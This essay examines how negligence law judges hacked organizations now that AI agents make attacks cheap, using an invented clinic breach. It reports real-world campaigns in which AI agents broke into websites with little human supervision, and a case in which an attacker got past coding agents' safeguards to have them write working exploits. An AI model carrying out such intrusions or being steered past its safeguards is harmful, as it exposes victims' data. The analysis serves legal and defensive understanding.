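# What care organizations owe against hacking when AI makes attacks cheap

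## How the law judges an organization that has been hacked

An organization that has been hacked is the victim of a crime, but it may also be liable to the people whose information it held. In the United States and Europe, that liability usually depends on whether the organization took reasonable care, meaning the precautions that a sensible organization in its position would have taken against foreseeable harm. An organization can pass this test without having had perfect security. Courts apply the test in lawsuits, regulators apply it in investigations, and insurers use versions of it when they sell policies or pay claims. AI models that find and exploit software flaws cheaply affect what counts as reasonable care, because which precautions are sensible depends on how likely an attack is and how soon it will come.

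### One breach and the parties to it

In an invented case, a clinic with sixty employees kept 30,000 patient records on its own server, which doctors could reach from home over the internet. In early March, the maker of the server's log-in program published a fix for a flaw, and the clinic's only IT employee scheduled the fix for the next quarterly maintenance, in April. In the last week of March, a criminal group used the flaw to get in, copied the records and offered them for sale.

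The criminal group is the attacker. The clinic is the defender, a term that covers any organization that runs systems or holds data and might be hacked. The software maker is the company or group of open-source volunteers that produces the flawed program. The AI developer is the company that trained and released the model the attacker used to turn the published fix into a working attack. If the model was open-weight, anyone can download and run it without the developer's supervision, so the developer may never learn of this use. An insurer sold the clinic a policy that covers some of the costs of a breach.

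The patients had no part in any of these decisions. Charlotte Tschider, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, points out in *Locking Down “Reasonable” Cybersecurity Duty* (2023) that organizations keep their security practices confidential, so the people who could be harmed can neither check those practices nor avoid the injury. Patients will rarely get anything from the attacker, so they sue someone they can find. In *Negligence & AI*, an article on lawsuits over harm from AI systems, Och (2026) observes that plaintiffs can name several companies at the start and use the exchange of evidence to find out which of them controlled the risk.

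A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in the way someone has set it up, that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw to break in, and a patch is a software update that removes the flaw. The clinic's vulnerability had a patch, but the clinic had not installed it. If the group had struck in February, the flaw would have been a zero-day, which is a vulnerability exploited before the software's maker has issued a patch. A patient could not then blame the clinic for failing to install one, and would have to argue that it should have kept the server off the open internet or noticed the intruder sooner.

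Many vulnerabilities are never used by criminals, and defenders have to choose which to fix first. To help them, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry. The flaw must have a number in the public register of vulnerabilities, there must be reliable evidence that someone has exploited it in a real attack, and there must be a clear remedy, normally the maker's patch. A failed attempt counts as exploitation, even against a decoy machine, but scanning for the flaw or publishing demonstration code does not.

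An entry dated mid-March would have given the clinic public notice that criminals were exploiting this flaw. The lack of an entry would have been weaker evidence in the clinic's favor. The catalog lists flaws only after attackers have used them, so it cannot warn the first victims, and it omits flaws that are easy to exploit but have not yet been exploited.

### The elements of negligence

Suppose a patient sues the clinic. The most widely available claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the defendant owed that care. The open textbook LibreTexts' *Negligence* gives the usual four elements, all of which the patient must establish. In the clinic's case they come out like this:

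- Duty: the clinic owed its patients an obligation to take reasonable precautions with their records.
- Breach: leaving the patch for April fell below the level of precaution that the duty demanded. (A breach of duty is a different thing from a data breach, and an organization can suffer the one without committing the other.)
- Causation: installing the patch in time would have kept the group out, and the patient's loss came from these records.
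- Damage: the patient suffered a loss that the law recognizes, such as money a fraudster took in the patient's name.

Some scholars split causation into factual cause and legal cause, and so count five elements of negligence. They complain that the four-part version conflates the two, according to UBC Wiki, a reference site at the University of British Columbia. Carelessness is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Legal cause, or proximate cause, limits how far responsibility extends. The Connecticut Supreme Court's test for legal cause, quoted by LawShelf, a legal education site, is whether the harm was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk" that the negligence created. Identity theft after a theft of records easily meets this test. A patient's car crash on the way to the clinic to complain does not, even if the patient would not have been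 on the road but for the breach, because a car crash is not the kind of harm that makes slow patching careless.

Duty and standard of care are easy to confuse. In the law-school course notes *Torts notes*, duty is whether the law holds this type of defendant, in this type of case, to any standard of care at all, and breach is whether this particular defendant failed to meet it. Duty is therefore a yes-or-no question about a whole class of relationships, such as that between clinics and their patients. The standard of care specifies which precautions the defendant must take, how thoroughly and how quickly. Tschider notes that duty is the one element the judge decides as a matter of law. The jury, if there is one, normally decides whether the defendant fell short. Much of the legal literature, including Tschider's article, uses "cybersecurity duty" for both the duty and the standard of care.

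Cheap AI attacks do little to change whether an organization owes a duty of care. If a clinic had a duty to take care with its patients' records in 2020, it still has that duty. But the standard of care, meaning the precautions the duty requires, may have changed.

These cases differ from ordinary accidents because a criminal used the opening that the clinic left. A defendant will argue that the crime, not the missing patch, caused the harm. Whether that argument succeeds depends on whether the attack was foreseeable. Tschider imagines a phone company whose network fails when hackers flood it with traffic, and concludes that a court would first consider whether the company could have foreseen such an attack, and only then what it owed its customers. The company need not have predicted the particular criminal or method. Och writes that in AI cases, courts tend to look at whether a reasonable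 actor should have anticipated the general category of risk. The defendant's own records can decide the question. If the clinic's January risk assessment rated the log-in server "high", the clinic can hardly claim in March that the attack was unforeseeable.

### Open standards and fixed rules

A fixed rule specifies in advance what a defender must do, such as install critical patches within fifteen days, while an open standard requires the defender to be reasonable and leaves the details for later. Most private defenders face open standards. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, a survey by Simon, Silverstein and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (2026), covers the main examples. US consumer protection law, as the Federal Trade Commission enforces it, and California's privacy statute both apply a standard of "reasonable" security, while European data protection law requires "appropriate"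 technical and organizational measures.

The clinic has more guidance than most organizations, because the Security Rule under US health-data law (the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, HIPAA) lists particular controls. The rule still leaves much open. It divides the controls into "required" and "addressable", allows organizations to adapt the addressable ones, and lets them take account of their own capabilities and risks. Tschider gives an example in which intruders used stolen administrator credentials to get into CHSPSC, a company that provides services to health-care organizations. The rule lists log-in monitoring as an addressable control and does not specify how much is enough. After the breach, the regulator nonetheless found CHSPSC's monitoring inadequate, partly because the FBI had warned the company that intruders were inside, and CHSPSC paid $2.3 million to settle.

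Some fixed rules exist, mostly for those who work in or sell to government. On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to sort their vulnerabilities by risk and fix each within a set time. Smith (2026) reports that agencies have three days to fix the worst ones. The order does not bind a private clinic, but it reaches some private companies indirectly. FedRAMP (2026), the federal program that approves cloud services for government use, made matching rules mandatory from December 7, 2026. Businesses that take payment cards must also meet detailed security standards, which the card companies wrote.

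Fixed security rules for everyone can take years to write, as the health sector shows. At the end of 2024, US health officials proposed a stricter Security Rule that would require organizations to patch critical vulnerabilities within fifteen days and high-severity ones within thirty, according to the compliance guide *HIPAA Security Rule 2026 Changes*. The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* describes it as the first major update in more than ten years to a 23-year-old rule. The law firm Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* (2026) explains that the July 2027 date is only a planning estimate, and the existing rule stands in the meantime. A separate change to the health privacy rule became final in November 2026, five years and eleven months after it was proposed, according to Alder's *HIPAA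 Privacy Rule Update* (2026). Officials finished a different health privacy rule in a single year, in 2024, but a Texas federal court struck down most of it in June 2025, according to the law firm Troutman (2026).

A deadline that takes years to enact may be out of date on the day it takes effect. Drafters can avoid this by citing an outside authority that updates its guidance, but then the rule becomes vague again. The proposed Security Rule would require encryption in line with "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords in line with "current authoritative source recommendations". The EHR Association (2026), the trade group of health-record software makers, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* that the text never names the authorities.

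The open standard can change with the threat without new legislation, and it fits precautions to the defender. Tschider compares a boutique holding 100 customer addresses with a manufacturer holding 100,000 confidential supplier quotes. Both might encrypt their databases, but we could tell very little from that alone about whether either had acted sensibly. Applying identical controls to every system, whatever the risk, is expensive and protects poorly. Fixed rules also encourage box-ticking. Tschider cites the legal scholar David Thaw on a "race to the bottom", in which organizations meet the written requirement but their programs remain insecure.

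The legal standard is uncertain for defenders before a breach and for everyone after one. A clinic that cannot tell whether better patching will protect it in court may prefer to spend on insurance and lawyers, neither of which keeps an attacker out. Tschider also warns that a court may wrongly treat the break-in itself as proof of carelessness. The standard can also tighten without any announcement. Simon and colleagues believe that patching cycles "measured in weeks, rather than minutes" are unlikely to satisfy regulators and customers for much longer. This is a law firm's forecast to its clients, and the move toward faster patching is more believable than "minutes", which looks exaggerated when the federal government gives its own agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws.

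### Where courts find the standard

Courts have little precedent on how much care an organization owes against hacking. As of 2023, Tschider had found no case that both analyzed the duty and went beyond a motion to dismiss, the early stage at which a defendant asks the judge to throw out the claim. Some plaintiffs could not show an injury that federal courts accept. Other cases settled, and judges who did discuss the duty mostly spoke in general terms. A court that has to decide what was reasonable therefore relies on other sources.

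Courts judge an organization's care partly by custom, meaning what similar organizations actually do. If most small clinics patch quarterly, that helps a defendant clinic that does the same, but it doesn't settle the case, because a whole industry can be careless. Courts also look to statutes. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a law written for some other purpose supplies the standard of care, and a patient who proves a violation doesn't have to argue separately about what a reasonable clinic would have done. The doctrine helps the patient less when the statute itself only requires "reasonable" security.

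Courts also look to security frameworks, such as the Cybersecurity Framework from the US standards agency NIST or the international standard ISO 27001. Organizations choose controls from these frameworks according to their risks, so following one does not settle whether an organization took reasonable care. Tschider gives the example of banks that sued a chain of convenience stores after thieves took card data. The chain had implemented the card industry's standards, but a Pennsylvania federal court held that it still owed a separate duty of reasonable care.

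Contracts can set the standard more exactly if the parties write specific terms. HIPAA requires the clinic to include security terms in its agreements with suppliers that handle patient data, which turns a regulatory duty into a promise the clinic can enforce. But many contracts require only "reasonable security", and a court must then use custom to interpret them.

Expert witnesses tie these materials to the facts by explaining what a competent administrator would have done with that server in that month. Och expects courts in AI cases to rely on such testimony together with industry practice, voluntary frameworks and the defendant's own internal policies. Those policies can hurt the defendant. If the clinic's handbook promised patches within seven days, the patient's lawyer will present that deadline as the standard the clinic set for itself. Och advises companies to adopt policies they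 can carry out rather than have none.

Tschider proposes organizing all this with a two-part test. "Static" duties are measures that nearly every organization should have in place, such as risk assessments and access controls. Tschider suggests that patching the flaws in CISA's catalog may be one of them. "Dynamic" duties depend on the current threat, much as a driving speed that is legal on a dry road can be negligent on ice. No court is bound by this test, but it shows how AI could matter. Cheap attacks change the threat, and if they last long enough, some dynamic duties become static. CISA is already pushing in that direction. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that the agency's acting director "strongly encourages all partners" to adopt similar measures. A patient could offer that advice as evidence of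 what reasonable care requires, but not as a rule the clinic broke.

None of this sets a number of days within which the clinic had to patch. The Security Rule required it to assess its risks, its peers may have patched quarterly, and an expert might testify that three weeks was far too long for a server facing the internet. A judge or jury would have to choose among these, perhaps by weighing what faster patching would have cost against the loss it would have prevented. Anyone who sets or applies the standard must decide which precautions the law should now require, of which organizations, and how fast they must act. They must also decide who bears the loss when a defender has taken those precautions in time and the attacker still gets in: the defender, the software maker, the AI developer, an insurer or the patients.

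## Establishing how far AI has made attacks cheaper and faster

Whether the clinic waited too long to install its patch depends on how likely an attack was during those weeks. A judge learns little about that likelihood from a witness who testifies only that AI has made hacking easier. Four things may have changed, and each can change without the others: what a successful break-in costs, how much skill the attacker needs, how many flaws people have found, and how soon attackers use a flaw after it is disclosed. For example, cheaper attacks expose small organizations that were once not worth a criminal's time, while faster exploitation mostly hurts organizations that patch slowly.

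A court should judge a defender by what the defender could have known before the breach, and most of the good evidence dates from the second half of 2026. A clinic could fairly answer that nobody had published this evidence yet if it was breached in March 2026, but not if it was breached in March 2027.

### What a break-in costs

The most detailed cost figure comes from *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), a study for the security company NorForge. Cairn is a free program that coordinates teams of AI agents, and another firm had found it on a criminal's server in September. Operators control it from a web page, which some forget to protect with a password. Snorre searched for these open control panels with Shodan and Censys, two search engines that index machines connected to the internet, and found more than twenty that were probably run by criminals. The panels showed the operators' targets,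 their instructions and how far the agents had got.

Cairn is a general problem-solver that can be used to break into websites, among other things. The operator sets a starting point and a goal. The agents then take turns deciding what to try and posting what they have learned to a shared board, where the operator can also add hints. One attack on a large US online retailer ended with a web shell on the site, which is a hidden page that lets an intruder run commands on the server.

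Fourteen panels seemed to belong to a single Chinese-speaking operator or group that was attacking online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story about the same research, reports that between September 25 and mid-October the agents tried more than 1,200 sites and got into more than 100, including sites connected to the manufacturers Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. The operator's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. Snorre estimated that the whole campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens (the units AI companies bill by), or about $50 per successful break-in.

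That $5,000 also covered the failed attempts. The agents spent roughly $4 on each site they tried and failed on about eleven of every twelve. For a small defender, the $4 is the more worrying number, because at that price an attacker has little reason to skip anyone. This attacker was still selective. The task lists covered shops with traffic of at least 200,000, and software had already checked that each shop would accept an order. Even with cheaper break-ins, attackers still have to pick victims worth robbing and turn access into money.

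An expert witness should be careful with the $50 figure, because it covers only tokens and leaves out servers and the work of building the system that fed targets to the agents. There is no matching figure for human hackers attacking the same shops, so it shows that break-ins are cheap but not how far the price has fallen. The sample consists of attackers careless enough to leave their panels open, and Snorre assumes that state-sponsored hackers are more careful. The break-ins also varied in seriousness. SharkNinja told Reuters that the intruder had reached a standalone site holding only product support information, Deere had no sign that anyone had seen sensitive data, and Reuters could not establish how much data had left any of the victims. The $50 is therefore an estimate of what it cost to get into a company's website, and stealing 30,000 patient records from a clinic might cost more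 or less than that.

### How much skill the attacker needs

The operator in the Cairn case personally did little of the hacking. In one attack, the agents found no weakness in a big company's main application, so they searched digital records for other machines associated with the company. They found a control panel open to the internet, with a subtle flaw in how it handled data. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had used the flaw to run commands on the server. Snorre, who has worked in security for nearly thirty years, told Reuters that this was beyond novices who run other people's tools.

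A second case involved an attacker with modest skills. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 sessions from a server where the attacker had run two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Many of the attacker's prompts were vague, but Claude researched the services a company had exposed, identified likely vulnerabilities, wrote the exploit code and checked that it worked. The attacker got past most of the agents' safeguards with little trouble.

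Some attackers are still much more dangerous than others. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for misuse related to hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, the ability to organize AI systems into a working operation, separated the high-risk actors from the low-risk ones, while technical skill no longer did. The sample includes only people who used Anthropic's models and got caught, so it may miss the most careful attackers, but the finding fits the other two cases. It weakens a defendant's argument that only an expert could have carried out an attack, because a technically difficult attack can still be foreseeable if anyone with a subscription can order one.

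### The attacks of autumn 2026

By November 2026 there were several official warnings. For a court deciding whether an ordinary organization should have expected an attack, these are better evidence than a few well-documented campaigns, which do not settle the question.

The FBI issued a notice about ARTEX, an open-source tool for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) reported on November 17 that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August to automate intrusions, from first surveying a network to removing data. Their targets included health care, law, banking, manufacturing and government. According to TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026), some attackers got into networks in under three hours.

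ARTEX is widespread. *Inside ARTEX*, published by the security vendor Check Point on November 5, 2026, counted 2,557 systems that had hosted the tool, of which 1,608 were live and open to the public at the time. It also found that criminals set an objective and often left the agents to pursue it with very little supervision. However, the 2,557 figure counts installations rather than attackers. Security teams also run such tools, and Snorre found many apparently legitimate tests among the exposed panels.

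Japan was hit early. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers three campaigns that the security firm TrendAI analyzed in October, one of which used a system of 44 agents against Japanese targets. Japan was also among the main targets of the Cairn operator. By October 20, Reuters was describing a series of well-publicized hacks in Japan and South Korea that observers attributed to criminals using AI.

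On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) quotes the statement at length. The NCSC attributed much of the drop in cost to free attack tools combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The AI agents worked faster than human attackers, searched exhaustively and learned at once from their failures. But the NCSC also wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", that the agents' tools gave them nothing a typical attacker lacked, and that following best practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were easy to detect because the agents made so much noise on the network, although the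 agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

Both sides could use this in court. A patient suing the clinic would argue that if nearly all these attacks were preventable, the clinic must have neglected something basic. The clinic could reply that the NCSC was describing the incidents it happened to see, and that "best practice" is a higher bar than reasonable care for a business with one IT employee. But it is now harder to argue that a mistake would probably have gone unnoticed, because AI agents are more likely than human intruders to find the same mistakes. If a defender runs fifty internet-facing systems and has made a mistake on one of them, a human intruder with an afternoon to spare may never find it, but an agent that checks all fifty probably will. The NCSC's own example is a forgotten key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can find in minutes.

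The rise in AI-assisted attacks need not mean an equal rise in attacks overall, since some criminals will have switched tools. Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's annual report gave a more cautious assessment. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that officials saw a surge in vulnerabilities that software makers were finding and fixing, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements are compatible if the autumn attackers were mostly using old vulnerabilities and did not yet have most of the newly found ones.

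### How many flaws AI finds, and how many get fixed

Most of the public numbers on newly found flaws come from Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that in April 2026 the company gave about fifty partner organizations access to Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from general release because safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough. Within weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

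Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22 the model had reported 23,019 flaws and estimated that 6,202 of them were of high or critical severity. Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. If the rest are similar, a better estimate of the number of serious flaws is about 3,900.

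Fixing has gone far more slowly. Anthropic estimated in May that it had reported 530 serious flaws to software maintainers, who had patched 75. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a broader count of 97 fixes. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has since tracked Anthropic's published ledger in Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports Anthropic's latest figures.

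| Date in 2026 | Source | Flaws counted | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | Anthropic | 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers | 75 |
| May 22 | Cloud Security Alliance | 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers, apparently of any severity | 97 |
| September 8 | Garrity | 26,153 findings, reported or not | 202 |
| November 9 | VulnCheck | 37,966 findings, reported or not | 217 |
| November 30 | EconoTimes | 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects | 629 |

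In May, Anthropic had not yet reported most of the 6,202 serious flaws, and maintainers cannot fix flaws they haven't been told about. Dividing the 97 fixes by that total gives under 2 percent, which understates the share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed. Fixes are also unlikely to have tripled in the three weeks between the last two rows, so the two counts probably measure different things. Anyone who cites one of them should say what it measures.

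On any of these counts, finding flaws has become much easier than fixing them. Anthropic said the number of fixes in May was low partly because maintainers were still early in their usual 90 days and some fix flaws without announcing it. But it also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. Garrity is more critical, noting that between September and November Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to its total but recorded just 15 more fixes, and that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Companies that fix their own code have done better. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, they used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

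These discoveries are limited evidence about attacks, because a flaw known only to its finder and the maintainer does no damage until someone else discovers it. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public register of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about half a percent of the year's total, and knew of attackers exploiting only two of them. A defendant could fairly cite that against the claim that AI discovery has already given attackers a large number of usable flaws. It is weaker evidence about the future, because other people with similar models can find the same flaws and need not report them.

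### How soon attackers use a new flaw

The php2shell flaws show how quickly attackers can start exploiting newly discovered flaws. Researchers found them with the help of AI models in October 2026, after about a decade in which they had gone unnoticed in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. Lake (2026) reports in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, a Fortune article on what security experts were calling "Black October", that CISA had not yet seen anyone exploit the flaws on October 21. On October 26 it added them to its catalog of exploited flaws and gave federal agencies until October 29 to fix them. An organization that patches monthly could have been breached before its next maintenance day, as could many that patch weekly.

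AI helped to find these flaws, but the five-day figure doesn't measure how much AI speeds up exploitation. The dates alone don't show that the attackers used AI to write their exploits, and criminals have always moved quickly on famous flaws in popular software. Evidence from Darktrace, a security vendor, has a similar limit. Its researchers saw attackers exploit another flaw, React2Shell, at scale within days of disclosure, and identified one piece of AI-written malware among the tools. Attackers compromised one vulnerable cloud machine less than 120 seconds after it went online. That shows how fast automated scanning finds a new target once a working exploit exists, not how fast attackers produce the exploit.

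Jones (2026), a senior vice president at Darktrace, goes further and says that exploitation often begins before a flaw has a public identifier, an advisory or an entry in CISA's catalog. If so, those flaws are effectively zero-days, and faster patching would not have helped. Darktrace has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells products that look for intruders without relying on known signatures. The claim is still plausible, since the catalog lists only flaws that someone has already exploited.

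Lawyers are likely to confuse these figures with the ones on how long a break-in takes. The FBI's three hours and the Cairn operator's 23 hours run from the start of an attack, however old the weakness is, so they help show how quickly a defender needs to notice an intruder. The time between disclosure and exploitation matters for how quickly it should patch. A few notorious cases are a poor guide to that time because attackers ignore thousands of other flaws. An expert should start from a survey of exploitation across many flaws, such as the one Garrity's firm published for the first half of 2026, and use php2shell to show how bad the worst cases are.

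### How long defenders can stay ahead

Project Glasswing is meant to give defenders a head start by having them use the strongest model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on June 2 that about 150 more organizations would join the first fifty. The clinic is not one of them, and it benefits only if its software vendors issue patches and it installs them.

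In May, Anthropic predicted that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. That model had just become the first to complete both of the simulated attacks that the UK's AI Security Institute was then using as tests. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that by December 1 two models had solved the institute's hardest test so far, a practice network with no deliberately planted flaws. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urged organizations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies summarizes NCSC's advice as exposing less to the internet and patching within hours.

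Any lead over criminals lasts only until open-weight models reach equal skill. A company that runs its own model can refuse requests and close accounts, as Anthropic did 832 times. Once anyone can download an equally skilled model, there is no account to close, users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. The lead can end sooner if criminals get access to the restricted models. The Cairn campaign appeared to combine Claude Code with models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, and the NCSC's mention of illegal resellers also suggests that criminals may get such access.

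How much protection clinics get from the lead that the best restricted models have over open-weight ones depends on how long it takes to fix flaws and install the fixes. Software makers usually have 90 days from a flaw's discovery before its finder publishes the details. A clinic that patches quarterly could take another 90 days to install the fix. If open-weight models trail by less than those six months, attackers may be able to use them to find the flaw before the clinic installs the fix. Many flaws would take longer, because a finding can wait months before anyone reports it. In May, Anthropic had a backlog of 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet disclosed. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic now plans to cut the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days, starting in January 2027. That would leave less time for someone else to find a flaw before its maker fixes it, but it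 would also put more pressure on maintainers who are already behind.

A head start in finding new flaws may matter more later, if defensive AI catches up. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Fortune that the attackers' advantage could be temporary, because AI might eventually install patches automatically without interrupting a website. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, thinks autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on, and expects AI to help attackers more in the short term. But a head start does not help with a forgotten key or a server that should never have been on the open internet. Weaknesses like these account for most of what the NCSC saw in the autumn, and cheap models already in circulation can find them.

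## Weighing a precaution's cost against the loss it prevents

Even if a court accepts that attacks have become cheaper, it still has to decide what the clinic should have done in response. The clinic could have patched faster, paid someone to watch its network at night, kept fewer old records online, or carried on as before. The established way to choose among these options in negligence law is to compare what a precaution costs with the harm it would prevent.

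### Learned Hand's formula

The best-known version of this comparison comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit appeal about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. The attendant of the *Anna C* went ashore on the afternoon of January 3, 1944, and stayed away. The next day, a deckhand and a harbormaster who had come to move another barge adjusted the *Anna C*'s mooring lines carelessly. Six barges drifted off together, and a tanker's propeller broke a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, and it sank with its cargo of flour.

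The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. Judge Learned Hand went through a century of decisions on absent attendants and found no general rule. The owner's duty, Hand wrote, depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

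B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula, but he explained what makes its variables larger or smaller. A coming storm raises the danger, and so does a crowded harbor where tugs are constantly moving barges. These dangers have to be weighed against an attendant's need to go ashore sometimes, because the barge must not be "the bargee's prison". In a busy wartime harbor, the owner should have expected careless handling of the lines, so it needed someone aboard during daylight working hours. The court left open whether it needed someone at night. The owner recovered only two-thirds of the damage from the sinking.

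The case resembles a hacking case in that other people's wrongdoing set the barge adrift. The owner still bore part of the loss because it should have expected that kind of wrongdoing. Under the formula, conduct that is reasonable in a quiet harbor can also be careless in a busy one. Quarterly patching could likewise have been reasonable in 2020 and be careless in 2027.

### Counting only what the precaution changes

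Hand's version compares the cost of a precaution with the whole expected loss, as if the precaution would remove the danger completely. Few security measures do that. Suppose the clinic has a 10 percent chance of a breach each year, and a breach would cost $5 million. The expected loss is $500,000 a year. Read literally, the formula would require any precaution that costs less than that, including a $150,000 one that hardly works. The better comparison is between the *added* cost and the *fall* in the expected loss. If the precaution affects only the probability, a court should require it when

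added cost < fall in probability × loss

The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021) proposes a test of this form for cases about personal information. The Sedona Conference is a US research institute whose working groups draft guidance for lawyers and judges. Its formula is

B2 − B1 < (P × H)1 − (P × H)2

where H is the harm, 1 marks the security the organization had, and 2 marks the security it would have had with an additional or different measure. If the inequality holds, the organization's security was unreasonable. No court has to follow the proposal, but it makes explicit several things that Hand left vague. The burden includes outages and lost service as well as money. It also includes any new risk that the measure creates, such as encryption that hides an attacker's traffic from the people watching for it. The harm includes what other people would suffer,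 not only the person suing.

One of Sedona's invented cases resembles the clinic's. A start-up that holds mortgage data learns from a security test that its main product has a flaw. It schedules the fix for an overhaul about six months later, but hackers break in before then. The plaintiff's expert estimates that an immediate fix would have lowered the chance of a harmful breach from 12.2 percent to 1.7 percent. With a loss of $740,000, that reduction is worth $77,700. The emergency repair would have cost $5,000, but the company's expert shows that it also carried a 59 percent risk of a two-day outage, which would have cost customers $35,000 a day. That risk adds $41,300, for a total burden of $46,300. The delay was unreasonable because this burden is less than the benefit of an immediate fix.

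The $740,000 loss is the least reliable number in this example. It comes to less than four cents for each of the roughly 20 million borrowers whose data the company held. A higher figure would strengthen the result, and the repair would have been worth making for any loss above about $441,000.

### When an attack is worth making

The probability of a storm doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the harbor, but the probability of a hack depends partly on an attacker's own calculation. Someone who hacks for money will attack when

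cost of the attack < chance of success × gain

Suppose an attack on the clinic has a 10 percent chance of success and a successful one would bring in $50,000 after the expense of selling the records. The attack would bring in $5,000 on average, so it is worth making if it costs $50 but not if it costs $20,000. At these odds, a $20,000 attack is profitable only against victims worth more than $200,000 to the attacker, while a $50 attack is profitable against any worth more than $500. The figures are illustrative but plausible, since the Cairn operator's agents got into about one site in twelve and used about $4 of tokens on each site they tried.

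*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, examines this calculation in more detail. The attacker's costs include finding victims and turning access into money, and the average gain has to cover the failures too. The article calls cost "the principal brake on attacker effort" and notes that a costless attack would have no such limit. This limit helps explain why so many careless people have escaped harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a password based on a dog's name. An attacker who knew the name might occasionally get into a bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

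Cheaper attacks also make it easier to choose victims. Suppose one organization in 10,000 is worth attacking, and an attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* calculates that the attacker must then find an outward sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the others. Such a sign is very hard to find. Even a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as among those without it. If attacks become fifty times cheaper, one success in 1,000 is enough, and the sign need only be 10 times as common among profitable targets.

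Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to software in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. The value of an exploit is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. A program with 10,000 users is easier to break into than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times easier, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. AI lowers this cost, which makes obscure programs worth attacking. It may also raise the profit per victim, because a model can read stolen files and work out what each victim would pay most to keep private.

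Attackers' high fixed costs used to protect organizations that patched slowly, as well as small ones. Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that, because exploits were expensive to develop, attackers working at scale would use only one vulnerability per version of a program, prefer easy ones and be slow to adopt new ones. Data on two million attack signatures bore this out. A clinic could then leave most patches for the quarterly maintenance day without much risk, because attackers were slow to use the flaws.

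This model leaves out attackers who want secrets or disruption rather than money. It also treats the attacker's gain as fixed, although the price of stolen records could fall if many more criminals steal them. A clinic whose records would sell for less than the cost of selling them would still be unprofitable to attack, however little a break-in costs.

### The clinic's patching decision

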